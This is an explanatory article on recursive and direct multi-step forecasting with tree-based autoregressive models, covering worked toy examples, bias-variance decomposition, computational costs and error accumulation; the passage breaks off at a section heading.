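# Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting with tree-based autoregressive models

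## What is a multi-step forecast, and how does a tree model predict a series?

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the number of units of one product that a shop sells each day. A multi-step forecast predicts the next several values of the series. Retailers need such forecasts to order stock, and electricity suppliers need them to plan generation, because both must act well in advance.

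*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a typical task. Contestants first received 1,913 days of daily unit sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, and had to forecast sales for each of the next 28 days. The horizon, h, is the number of steps ahead that a forecast reaches, so tomorrow is h = 1 and the furthest day is h = H, here 28. All 28 forecasts start from day 1,913, so day 1,941 must be forecast without the sales from the 27 days in between.

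### From a series to a training table

The simplest way to forecast a series from its own past is to assume that each value depends on the few values before it:

y(t) = f(y(t−1), …, y(t−p)) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the value on day t, f is an unknown function, and ε(t) is noise, a random amount that past values do not predict. Statisticians call this form autoregressive because it predicts a series from its own past values. These inputs are called lags. Lag 1 is yesterday's value, and lag 7 is the value on the same weekday last week. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, add the standard assumptions that the noise averages zero, has constant variance, and is independent from one day to the next. Real sales rarely meet all of these assumptions, but the form is a workable starting point.

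To estimate f, the forecaster turns the series into a table whose rows each pair one value with the values just before it. For example, nine days of invented sales (5, 3, 8, 4, 6, 7, 2, 8, 3) give six rows with three lags.

| Day | Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

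Days 1 to 3 lack a full set of lags, so they cannot be targets. In general, T observations and p lags give T − p rows, so each extra lag removes a row, which is a problem when the series is short. Any method that predicts one column from the others can be fitted to this table. The result is a one-step model, because the target is always one day after the latest input.

The choice of lags can determine whether the model works. Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, give the example of a quarterly series that runs 5, 5, 5, 10 every year. Lag 1 is nearly useless, since a 5 comes before another 5 twice a year and before the 10 once. Lag 4, the value from the same quarter a year earlier, predicts the series perfectly. They also forecast 24,000 real quarterly series eight quarters ahead. They scored each forecast by dividing its average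 absolute error by the average absolute error, on the historical data, of a simple rule that repeats the value from a year before, so lower is better. A single regression tree scored 1.58 with lag 1 alone and 1.34 with lags 1 to 4. By the same reasoning, a model of daily sales with a weekly pattern should include lag 7.

The table can also include features other than lags. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists averages of past sales, calendar columns and prices as the usual additions in retail work.

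### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree splits its training rows into two groups with a yes-or-no test on the inputs, then splits those groups again with further tests. The final groups are called leaves. For a new case, the tree predicts the average target of the training rows in the leaf where the case lands.

The algorithm chooses the questions greedily, one at a time. Before any split, the best single prediction for the six rows above is their average target, 5, and the squared errors sum to 28. The algorithm then tries every threshold on every lag. The best threshold on lag 3 reduces the sum to 22, and the best on lag 2 reduces it to 16. Asking whether lag 1 is below 6.5 reduces it to 4, so the algorithm chooses that question. The rows where lag 1 is below 6.5 have targets 6, 7 and 8, so their leaf predicts 7, and the other rows have targets 4, 2 and 3, so their leaf predicts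 3. In this toy shop a busy day tends to precede a quiet one, and the tree has learned this pattern without anyone specifying it. Only the order of the values in a column affects the splits, so multiplying a whole column by a constant doesn't change how the rows are divided.

If the algorithm kept splitting until every leaf held a single row, the tree would reproduce the table exactly, including its noise, and would probably forecast new days badly. A tree with too few leaves misses real patterns. Because each leaf predicts an average of training targets, the tree cannot predict a value outside their range, which is a handicap for a series with a trend.

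A random forest deals with the noise by averaging many deep trees. Each tree sees its own random resample of the rows, and at each split the algorithm considers only a random subset of the columns. Bagging, an older method, omits the second step. A few strong columns then dominate every tree, so the trees make similar mistakes and averaging cancels little of the error. Martínez and Frías measured the gain on the same quarterly series, after subtracting each row's average from it. The single tree's score of 1.34 fell to 1.25 with bagging and 1.20 with a random forest. Exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values the most weight, still did better at 1.16. On 23,000 yearly series, the forest did better, scoring 3.17 against 3.44 for exponential smoothing. Trees are therefore competitive on short series of this kind, but hardly dominant.

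Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but builds them in sequence. In *CatBoost*, Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) define each new model as the old model plus one more tree multiplied by a small step size. With squared error, each new tree fits the residuals, which are the differences between the actual values and the current predictions. In the toy table, boosting can start from the average, 5. The residuals are then +1, +2 and +3 for the rows with low lag 1, and −1, −3 and −2 for the rest. A one-split tree fitted to these residuals predicts +2 and −2. With a step size of one half, the model's predictions move from 5 to 6 and 4. A second tree moves them to 6.5 and 3.5, and further trees approach 7 and 3. Small steps let later trees use other lags and thresholds.

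Most of this work is done with three software libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which differ mainly in speed and in how they guard against fitting noise. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) adds a penalty for each leaf and for large leaf values. With halved squared error, a leaf's value becomes the sum of its residuals divided by n + λ, where n is the number of rows in the leaf and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the first leaf above would add 6/4 = 1.5 instead of 2, before the step size shrinks it further. Ordinary boosting computes a row's residual from a model that has already used that row's target, which makes the residuals misleading. CatBoost offers a mode that estimates each residual from other rows.

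According to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), boosting usually outperforms random forests but has more settings to tune, and Martínez and Frías left it out of their automatic method for that reason. However, Januschowski and colleagues point out that the default settings of LightGBM and XGBoost are often competitive at the first attempt, and that one M5 entrant placed 59th using LightGBM with very little preparation of the inputs.

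### What a good forecast aims at

Most of the theory on multi-step forecasting measures accuracy by squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose that after a day like today the shop is equally likely to sell 4 units or 10. A forecast of 7 misses by 3 either way, for a squared error of 9. A forecast of 6 misses by 2 or 4, so its squared error averages 10. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is always the average of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows now, called the conditional mean. One step ahead, the conditional mean is f applied to the latest values. A leaf average estimates it by averaging what came next on past days that resembled today.

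Even the conditional mean misses, because the future contains noise. An actual model misses by more, for two further reasons. Ben Taieb and Atiya split the expected squared error accordingly. Write μ for the conditional mean at step h, ŷ for the model's forecast, and m for that forecast averaged over all the training sets that the same process could have produced. Then, for a given set of inputs,

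E[(y(t+h) − ŷ)²] = E[(y(t+h) − μ)²] + (μ − m)² + E[(ŷ − m)²]

where E denotes an average over possible futures and possible training sets. The first term on the right is the irreducible noise, which would remain even if the model were perfect. The second is the squared bias: how far the forecast lies from the conditional mean on average, whichever sample the model happened to train on. The third is the estimation variance, the amount by which the forecast would jump about if the forecaster trained the model on another sample. If the conditional mean is 6, the noise has variance 4, the model forecasts 5 on average, and its forecasts vary around 5 with variance 0.5, then the expected squared error is 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5.

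Reducing either bias or variance tends to increase the other. A tree with one split makes similar predictions whichever sample it is trained on, but it cannot represent a complicated f, so its bias is large. A very deep tree can fit almost any f, but it also fits the random quirks of its training sample. Some bias can remain even in a flexible enough model if the series is short. The noise term depends only on the process that generates the data, while bias and variance depend on the model and, beyond one step, on how the forecaster uses it to predict later days.

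### One model for many series

Short series are the main obstacle to keeping variance down, and a common remedy is a global model, a single model trained on the stacked tables of all the series. A local approach instead fits a separate model to each series. In the M5 data, one product in one store with 28 lags gives 1,885 rows, and stacking all 30,490 product-and-store combinations gives about 57 million. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that the larger sample protects against overfitting, the fitting of noise as if it were pattern. They also prove that one function can suit series that behave differently. For any set of local models, some single function of the series' histories makes the same forecasts. The proof lets that function use each entire history. If it uses only the last few values, two series with the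 same recent past must receive the same forecast, so global models generally need more lags than local ones. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) makes clear that pooling refers only to how the forecaster estimates the model, so each series can still get its forecast from its own lags alone.

### The missing input

The toy tree can now forecast day 10. Lag 1 is the 3 units sold on day 9, which is below 6.5, so the tree predicts 7. The forecast for day 11 needs the sales of day 10, which have not been observed, and the forecast for day 12 needs the sales of day 11, which are also unknown. A model with more lags has the same problem but loses its inputs gradually. With lags 1 to 7 and a 28-day horizon, the forecast for the second day lacks one of its seven inputs, the third lacks two, and from the eighth day onward all seven are missing. The recursive strategy fills the gaps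 with the model's own predictions, while the direct strategy trains a separate model for each step ahead, using only values already observed.

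## How do the recursive and direct strategies work, step by step?

The nine days of invented sales (5, 3, 8, 4, 6, 7, 2, 8, 3) are enough to run both strategies by hand, using a model with two lags. Dropping lag 3 lets day 3 serve as a target, so the one-step table now has seven rows. Suppose that a tree trained on those rows has three leaves:

- If lag 1 is 6.5 or more, the forecast is 3.
- If lag 1 is below 6.5 and lag 2 is below 7.5, the forecast is 7.67.
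- If lag 1 is below 6.5 and lag 2 is 7.5 or more, the forecast is 6.

A random forest could grow this tree if its random choice of columns left only lag 2 for the second split. The task is to forecast days 10, 11 and 12 from the end of day 9.

### The recursive strategy

The recursive strategy needs one trained model and a loop:

1. Train a one-step model.
2. Forecast the next value from the latest p values of the series.
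3. Append the forecast to the series as if it were an observation.
4. Return to 2 until the forecasts reach step H.

| Step | Day | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 (observed) | 8 (observed) | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 (predicted) | 3 (observed) | 7.67 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.67 (predicted) | 6 (predicted) | 3 |

By day 12 no observed input is left. In general, after p steps every lag is a prediction. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, write this stage as

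ŷ(T+h) = f̂(ŷ(T+h−1), …, ŷ(T+h−p)), for h > p

Here T is the last observed day and f̂ is the trained one-step model. Past sales still matter, but only through the earlier forecasts.

In training, by contrast, every row of the table holds observed inputs. The usual checks during training also use observed inputs. For example, the R package mlr3forecast lets a user hold back the most recent data to test a recursive model while it trains, but the resulting scores measure one-step-ahead accuracy with observed lags.

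Lag k is an observed value through step k and a prediction from step k + 1 onward. A model therefore needs recursion only when some lag is shorter than the horizon, according to *Autoregressive Forecasting (Recursive Ensembles)*, a guide to the R package modeltime.ensemble. Sometimes a single input creates the need. Nixtla, which develops the Python library mlforecast, gives an example that uses LightGBM to forecast hourly series 24 hours ahead. The model's seven lags (24, 48 and so on up to 168 hours) and two of its three moving averages use only values at least 24 hours old, so they never include predictions. The third moving average covers the 24 hours just before the target, so by step 24 it includes 23 predictions and one observation.

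### What a recursive pipeline does at each step

Moving averages are one reason a working recursive pipeline is longer than the four lines above. Suppose the shop's model also used the average of the last three days, the latest change in sales, the weekday and the planned price. The table keeps the forecasts for days 10 and 11 fixed at 6 and 7.67 to show how each input changes. An asterisk marks a value that depends on a prediction.

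| Input | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 3 | 6* | 7.67* |
| Lag 2 | 8 | 3 | 6* |
| Average of the last three days | 4.33 | 5.67* | 5.56* |
| Latest change (lag 1 minus lag 2) | −5 | +3* | +1.67* |
| Weekday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
| Planned price | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

After each forecast, the program has to append the new value and recompute the averages and changes. For instance, mlr3forecast writes each prediction into the target column, so the next rolling mean includes it. If a program updated the lags but left the average at 4.33, the model would receive a combination of inputs that could not occur in its training rows. Once a rolling standard deviation covers predictions, it measures how much the forecasts vary, and forecasts usually vary less than sales do.

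Differencing the target is a separate operation. Forecasters often train a tree on day-to-day changes in sales instead of sales levels, so that its forecasts can follow a trend. The program differences the whole series once, before the loop begins, and runs the recursion entirely on changes. If the forecast changes are +3, +1 and −4, the program adds them cumulatively to the last observed value, 3, to get levels of 6, 7 and 3. mlr3forecast rejects a pipeline with the differencing inside the loop.

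The shop already knows the calendar and its planned prices, so the program does not forecast them. It looks up their values for the target day and joins them to the lags. The direct strategy also requires this: a model for three days ahead needs the price on the target day, which may differ from the price on the day of the forecast.

Temperature and competitors' prices are harder, because nobody knows them in advance. A recursive model that uses the previous day's temperature can use today's for step 1, but step 2 requires tomorrow's, which the forecaster has to predict too. *ForecastedFeatureForecaster*, in the Python library Yohou, automates this by training one forecaster for the inputs and passing its output to the model for the target. Errors in the input forecasts then carry over into the sales forecast.

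A test can easily hide those mistakes. *Regression Models*, a tutorial for Darts, another Python library, uses measured weather in place of weather forecasts in a model of household electricity use in Zurich, for demonstration only. A serious test run this way would evaluate the model as if it had perfect weather forecasts. Direct models can avoid the problem because each can use the temperature measured up to the day the forecast is made. The model for step h is trained on rows with the same gap between the latest temperature and the target as it will have in use.

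### The direct strategy

The direct strategy has no loop, but it needs more models:

1. For each step h from 1 to H, pair the p latest values known on each past day with the value h days later.
2. Train a separate model on each set of pairs.
3. Give the p latest observed values to all H models. The output of model h is the forecast for step h.

Building the training tables only requires shifting the target. The inputs stay in place, and each further step ahead adds a target column equal to the previous one moved up by one row.

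| Forecast made on day | Value the day before | Latest value | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 | none | none |

The "1 day later" column is the target of the one-step model, so the tree for step 1 can be the same as before. A three-leaf tree fitted to the "2 days later" column has the same two tests as the one-step tree but different leaf values. It predicts 7 if the latest value is 6.5 or more. Otherwise, it predicts 3 if the value one day before the latest is below 7.5, and 7 if not. For three days ahead, the best single test is whether the value one day before the latest is below 5.5. The tree predicts 7 if it is below 5.5 and 2.5 otherwise.

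On day 9 the latest value is 3 and the previous day's value is 8. All three trees take these two observed values as input, and they forecast 6, 7 and 2.5 for days 10, 11 and 12. The recursive strategy gave 6, 7.67 and 3. The direct forecast for day 11 is the 7 units that the shop sold two days after day 4, the only earlier day when a low value followed an 8. It does not use the forecast for day 10.

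The two strategies give the same forecast at step 1 if they train on the same rows with the same settings. An example in the mlr3forecast documentation uses a single regression tree, trained on 115 months of airline passenger numbers, to forecast the next 29. Both strategies forecast 391.9 for the first month. For the second, the direct forecast is 324.8, while the recursive forecast is 391.9 again.

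Libraries differ in how they number the lags of a direct model. mlr3forecast counts lags back from the target day, so model h uses lags h to h + p − 1. The three-day tree above has lags 3 and 4, which are the sales of days 9 and 8 when the target is day 12.

Seasonal lags, such as sales on the same weekday one week before the target day, are useful as long as their values are known when the forecast is made. In AutoGluon, a Python library that automates much of model building, the direct model shifts its short lags with each step but keeps seasonal lags lined up with the target. It drops a seasonal lag only when the value is not yet available. With daily data, a model for 3 days ahead can use lag 7, but a model for 10 days ahead has to use lag 14 instead.

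### How many rows the direct strategy loses

The gaps at the bottom right of the table are missing targets, so the one-day model has seven rows, the two-day model six and the three-day model five. A series of T observations gives T − p − h + 1 rows for step h, which is h − 1 fewer than for step 1.

That loss is serious for a single short series. With three lags, the 115 months of airline data give 112 rows for one month ahead but only 84 for 29 months ahead, a quarter fewer. An M5 sales series with 28 lags loses much less, falling from 1,885 rows at one day ahead to 1,858 at 28 days ahead. Pooling doesn't change the share of rows that each series loses, but it makes the loss harmless because so many rows remain. The stacked M5 table loses fewer than a million of its 57 million rows.

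Very short series remain a problem even when pooled with others. A monthly series of 36 observations with 12 lags gives 24 training rows at one month ahead but only one at 24 months ahead, so the models for the longest horizons are trained mainly on the longer series.

The forecaster can also lose more training rows than necessary. Ben Taieb and colleagues define all H models over the same range of forecast days, ending H days before the last observation. This keeps the bookkeeping simple, but every model loses H − 1 rows, even the model for step 1. In the toy example, all three trees would train on the first five rows, and the one-day tree might no longer match the recursive one.

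### One model that uses only old lags

If every lag is at least H steps, the inputs for every forecast step are already available, so one model can forecast the whole horizon without recursion. The three-day tree can do this for the toy shop. It uses days 6 and 7 to forecast day 10, days 7 and 8 to forecast day 11 and, as before, days 8 and 9 to forecast day 12. Its forecasts for the three days are 2.5, 7 and 2.5.

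The drawback is that the nearest forecasts don't use the newest data. The forecast for day 10 leaves out sales on days 8 and 9, and it falls from 6 to 2.5. With a 28-day horizon, tomorrow's forecast would use no sales from the last 27 days. This may reduce accuracy only slightly when weekday, season and price explain most of the variation, but it reduces accuracy more when one busy week tends to follow another.

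Darts users can choose this variant by setting *multi_models* to false. The library then trains one model for the last step of the horizon and shifts the lags back to predict the earlier steps. By default, it trains one model per step on the same inputs. The single model saves training time and memory, but it loses as many training rows as the most distant direct model, so it needs a longer series.

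### What each strategy costs to run

Ben Taieb and colleagues rank the strategies by training time. Recursive forecasting takes one training run, direct forecasting takes H, and designs that forecast several steps in one block fall in between. The table assumes that training one model takes ten minutes and that the forecaster compares 20 settings.

| | Recursive, any horizon | Direct, H = 28 | Direct, H = 365 |
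|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | 1 | 28 | 365 |
| Time to train them once | 10 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | about 61 hours |
| Training runs to compare 20 settings | 20 | 560 | 7,300 |

A forecaster can shorten the search by choosing the settings at one step and reusing them for all the others. In mlr3forecast, all the direct models must share the same settings. A forecaster who needs only a few dates can train models for just those dates. Someone who orders stock for days 7 and 14 needs two direct models, while the recursive strategy still has to forecast all 14 days.

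The direct models do not depend on one another, so several computers or processor cores can train them at the same time. The Python library skforecast has a setting for this, described in its 2023 guide *Direct multi-step forecaster*. The speedup is often smaller than the number of models suggests, because boosting libraries can already use many cores to train one model. AutoGluon divides the cores among the models it trains together and limits their number so that they fit in memory. If it trains 8 models at a time, training the models for 28 steps takes four rounds, so each model gets a quarter of the total time allowed.

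Recursive prediction cannot spread its steps in this way, because the forecast for day 11 depends on the forecast for day 10. It can still forecast many series at once. For the M5 data, a program can predict day 1 for all 30,490 series in one batch, update their inputs and move on to day 2, so it needs 28 rounds regardless of the number of series.

The slower prediction can outweigh the time saved in training. Probabl's *Direct vs Recursive Forecasting*, a notebook from a company that supports scikit-learn, includes timings for boosted trees on one artificial series of 14,700 training points. The model used 30 lags and four rolling statistics and forecast 60 steps ahead.

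| | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.4 seconds | 17.6 seconds |
| Predicting from 60 successive dates | 27.8 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Total | 28.2 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

Direct training took 44 times as long as recursive training, somewhat less than the 60 models would imply. Both strategies ran a model 3,600 times at prediction time, so recursive prediction was probably slower because the program had to update its inputs at every step, while the direct program computed them once per date. The direct strategy was faster overall on this small problem. With a large training table and few forecast dates, training would take most of the time and the recursive strategy would be much faster.

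Training time can determine the choice of strategy before anyone compares accuracy. *Right-sizing Recommendations (RSR)* (2026), a study of virtual machine workloads in data centres, used XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM with recursion. It ruled out the purely direct strategy because that would need a separate model for every step.

### What the libraries do by default

mlforecast uses the recursive strategy by default. According to Nixtla's current guide, *one model per horizon*, setting *max_horizon* to 28 trains 28 direct models. Setting *horizons* to 7 and 14 instead trains models for only those two steps. skforecast has no default, so in version 0.20.1 (February 2026) the user must choose either ForecasterRecursive or ForecasterDirect.

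The choice of strategy also determines how far ahead the trained model can forecast. A recursive model can forecast any number of steps ahead, provided that its calendar and price inputs extend that far. A direct forecaster trained for 28 days has no model for day 29, so forecasting that day requires training another model.

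## Why do forecast errors grow with the horizon?

A recursive model can forecast any number of steps ahead, but its forecasts become less accurate as the horizon grows. The usual explanation is error accumulation: each forecast contains some error, and the next forecast takes it as an input. This explanation combines three separate sources of error. First, new noise enters the series every day, which would make even a perfect model's forecasts less accurate. Second, an imperfect model makes an error at every step, and recursion passes it on to later steps. Third, if the model is nonlinear, treating a predicted value as certain gives a wrong forecast even when the model is exactly right.

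### Noise that no model could predict

Let y(t) be the gap between a day's sales and their usual level. Suppose that on average 90% of the gap remains the next day:

y(t) = 0.9 · y(t−1) + ε(t)

The noise ε(t) has variance 1. Suppose the forecaster knows this equation exactly. If sales are 5 above their usual level on day T, their conditional mean is 4.5 above that level the next day, 4.05 above it the day after, and 0.9^h × 5 above it at step h.

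These forecasts still miss, because noise arrives after day T. At step 1 the error is ε(T+1), with variance 1. At step 2 it is ε(T+2) plus 0.9 times ε(T+1), so its variance is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model*, a set of online notes, continues this sum to step h. With φ for the coefficient and σ² for the noise variance, the error variance is

σ²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

In the example, the error variance is 2.47 at step 3 and 4.62 at step 10, which is nearly 90% of its limit of 1/0.19, or about 5.26. That limit is the variance of the series itself, because the forecast far ahead is close to the series mean, and its typical error is how far an ordinary day falls from that mean.

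Errors have no such limit if the series has no usual level to return to. With φ = 1, the series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus noise. The forecast error variance at step h is h times σ², so the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. Lockhart (2001) derives both cases in *STAT 804 Lecture 18 Notes*.

This part of the error cannot shrink as the horizon grows if the forecaster uses the whole past of a series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. It can shrink for a model with few lags. For example, in a quarterly series that repeats 5, 5, 5, 10 every year, the latest value predicts the next quarter poorly but the value four quarters ahead perfectly.

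### Model error that recursion carries forward

In practice the forecaster has to estimate φ. Suppose the true value is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.92. Recursion multiplies by 0.92 at every step, so its forecast for step h is 0.92^h y(T), where y(T) is the starting value. The conditional mean is 0.90^h y(T). The table gives the difference as a percentage of y(T).

| Steps ahead | Exact difference | Approximation h·φ^(h−1)·δ |
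|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The approximation comes from multiplying out the power. If the estimate is φ + δ, then

(φ + δ)^h = φ^h + h·φ^(h−1)·δ + terms in δ², δ³ and so on

Subtracting φ^h and dropping the small terms leaves h·φ^(h−1)·δ. The factor h appears because the wrong coefficient enters at each of the h steps, and φ^(h−1) appears because the other h − 1 multiplications shrink the error. Since h grows linearly and φ^(h−1) shrinks geometrically, their product rises to a peak and then falls toward zero. With φ = 0.9, the approximation peaks at steps 9 and 10. For φ close to 1, the peak comes at about step 1/(1 − φ), with a height of roughly 0.37·δ/(1 − φ). An estimation error of 0.02 is therefore minor when φ is 0.5 but serious when φ is 0.97.

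This error is small compared with the noise in the example. For a typical starting value, the average squared difference at step 10 is about 0.04, while the noise variance is 4.62. An estimation error of 0.02 is typical for a series with about 475 observations.

Forecast errors behave differently in short series. In *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*, Magnus and Pesaran (1989) calculated the expected squared error when the forecaster estimates both the coefficient and the intercept, which sets the usual level of the series. The table shows their results for φ = 0.9 and noise variance 1.

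| Steps ahead | Noise only | Estimated from 20 observations | Added by estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 1.12 |

By step 4, estimation error accounts for more than a quarter of the total. Part of it persists at all later steps, because a distant forecast is just the estimated mean and includes any error in that mean. In large samples of n observations, this part contributes about σ²/(n(1 − φ)²). With 100 observations and φ = 0.9, that is 1.0, compared with a noise variance of 5.26.

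Magnus and Pesaran also found that errors can fall with the horizon. When the true φ is 0 and the series has 20 observations, the expected squared error is 1.113 at step 1 and 1.054 at step 4. The best forecast is then the usual level at every step. An estimated φ of 0.2 would move the first forecast away from that level by 20% of the starting value, but the second by only 4%.

Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, extend the calculation to other smooth models. They approximate the estimation variance of a recursive forecast as the one-step estimation variance multiplied by an amplification factor, which depends on how strongly the h-step forecast responds to small changes in the one-step coefficients. For the one-lag model, the factor is (h·φ^(h−1))², which with φ = 0.9 is 15 at step 10 but 0.08 at step 50. They checked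 the formula at two steps ahead on simulated series with two lags. It matched the simulations closely when the observations contained little measurement error, but did worse when measurement error dominated, because the fitted coefficients were then biased.

### When carried error grows without limit

An error carried forward from one step to the next dies away only if the iterated model is stable. For a linear model with one lag, this means the estimated coefficient lies between −1 and 1. If the true daily coefficient is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.995, the forecast error peaks at 25% of the starting value around day 138 and falls to 13% by day 365. If the estimate is 1.01, the error at day 365 is about 38 times the starting value and continues to grow exponentially. In a nonlinear model, the slope of the fitted function at the current value replaces the coefficient. An error grows at that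 step if the slope is greater than 1 in absolute value and shrinks if it is smaller.

In *The Granularity Paradox*, Moreira (2026) notes that daily data give a model more training rows than monthly data but require 365 forecast steps instead of 12 to cover a year. Moreira writes the error as φ^h·y(T) − (φ + δ)^h·y(T) and concludes that even a small δ leads to "exponential divergence" over a daily horizon. That formula is the difference calculated above, so it shrinks to zero as h grows when both coefficients are below 1. Divergence requires an unstable estimate, which Moreira does not assume. The formula also leaves out future noise, usually the largest part of the error.

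The autoregressive coefficient is closer to 1 when the data are sampled more often. For example, a daily coefficient of 0.99 is equivalent to a 30-day coefficient of 0.74. When the coefficient is close to 1, a small estimation error affects the forecast more, and the estimate is more likely to exceed 1.

Moreira's experiment forecast a year of Portuguese public spending on IT services and measured the percentage error in the year's total, so it does not show general divergence either.

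| Model | Monthly data (12 steps) | Weekly data (52 steps) | Daily data (365 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX, a linear autoregressive model with an extra input | 20.7% | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| XGBoost | 21.0% | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| Holt-Winters, exponential smoothing with trend and season | 19.0% | 65.5% | 425.9% |

The ARIMAX error rose between monthly and weekly data, then stayed level between weekly and daily data, although the number of steps grew sevenfold. XGBoost was most accurate on daily data, but Moreira says only that it had lagged inputs, so its score is weak evidence about recursion. Only the Holt-Winters forecasts became far less accurate. The standard form of Holt-Winters extends the latest trend in a straight line, which multiplies any error in the slope by the number of steps. These results come from a single series.

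Models trained on day-to-day changes run a similar risk, because summing the predicted changes keeps every past error in the forecast at full size. If each predicted change is 0.01 too high, the forecast is 3.36 too high after 336 steps. Yang (2026), in *Leaky-integrator reconstruction*, tested this on 20 series, including exchange rates, electricity use and weather, with forecasts 336 steps ahead. The average absolute error, in units of each series' standard deviation, was 0.80 for a linear autoregression and between 1.56 and 3.80 for seven neural networks. The damage was worst on series with no lasting trend, which do not need differencing. Yang did not test trees, but summing carries a consistent bias forward whatever model produced it.

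### Plug-in error

Noise and estimation error affect linear models too, but plug-in error arises only when f is nonlinear. It remains even if the forecaster knows f exactly.

Take a process with one lag, and write a for f(y(T)), the correct forecast for step 1. The actual value on that day will be a + ε(T+1), so

y(T+2) = f(a + ε(T+1)) + ε(T+2)

Near a, a smooth function is approximately

f(a + ε) ≈ f(a) + ε·f′(a) + ½·ε²·f″(a)

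Here f′ is the slope of f, and f″ is its second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The noise averages zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. The square of the noise averages σ². The conditional mean at step 2 is therefore

f(a) + ½·σ²·f″(a)

Recursion returns f(a), so it leaves out the second term, which is half the noise variance times the second derivative. Ben Taieb and Atiya derive this result for any number of lags, with the derivatives taken with respect to lag 1. They show that the recursive forecast is still biased by this amount when the training set is so large that the one-step model is almost perfect, while the bias of a sufficiently flexible direct model goes to approximately zero.

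A small example shows where the term comes from. Suppose that after a day with y sales, the next day's sales average f(y) = 2 + (12 − y)²/20, so quiet days tend to follow busy ones. Tomorrow's forecast is 6, and actual sales will be 4 or 8 with equal probability, so the noise variance is 4.

| Sales tomorrow | Average sales the day after |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| Average of the two cases | 4.0 |
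| 6, as recursion assumes | 3.8 |

The second derivative of f is 0.1, so the formula gives ½ × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2, exactly the difference between 4.0 and 3.8. Recursion forecasts too low here because the curve bends upwards. It would forecast too high if the curve bent downwards, and it would be correct if f were a straight line. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would quadruple the plug-in error.

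The error persists at long horizons. In this example, the recursive forecast settles at about 4.7, the value that f maps to itself, while the true conditional mean settles at the series' long-run average of about 4.9.

Nonlinearity also changes how quickly the noise grows. Ben Taieb and Atiya put the noise variance at step 2 at

σ²(1 + f′²) + ½·σ⁴·f″²

for normally distributed noise. With f″ = 0 and f′ = 0.9 this reduces to the 1.81 calculated earlier. In the sales example the slope at 6 is −0.6, so the noise variance rises from 4 at step 1 to about 5.5 at step 2. The squared plug-in error is only 0.04, so here it would hardly affect measured accuracy. It could matter far more elsewhere. *A remark on least-squares and naive extrapolations* (1996) proves that for some one-lag models the gap between the recursive forecast and the conditional mean is arbitrarily large. A tree is made of flat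 steps and has no useful second derivative, so its plug-in error takes a different form.

### Forecasts are smoother than the data

A one-step model trains on real lags, but when forecasting recursively it receives predicted ones from step 2 onward. Predicted values vary less than real ones because they contain no noise. In the series with φ = 0.9, real values have a standard deviation of 2.29, while ten-step forecasts made from many different days have a standard deviation of 0.80. The typical change from one day to the next is about 1 in the data, but 0.09 between the forecasts for steps 9 and 10.

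Training on real lags and then forecasting from predicted ones does no harm if the fitted function is correct everywhere. But a flexible model is reliable only near inputs that were common in training, and the long runs of nearly equal lags that recursive forecasting can produce may have been rare. If the model has learned that sales rebound after sharp falls, it will seldom apply that pattern, because its own forecasts rarely fall sharply. The usual one-step test cannot reveal the problem because it uses real lags.

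Smooth inputs do not always make forecasts worse. Yang ran three neural networks with their own predicted changes as inputs, then with the real changes up to the day before each target. The average error was 1.8 with predicted inputs and 2.3 with real ones, even though the real inputs include information that no forecaster would have in advance. Most of the error came from adding up biased changes, and the predicted inputs partly damped it. The experiment used only networks trained on differences, so it does not settle how trees trained on sales levels behave.

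### What the direct strategy removes

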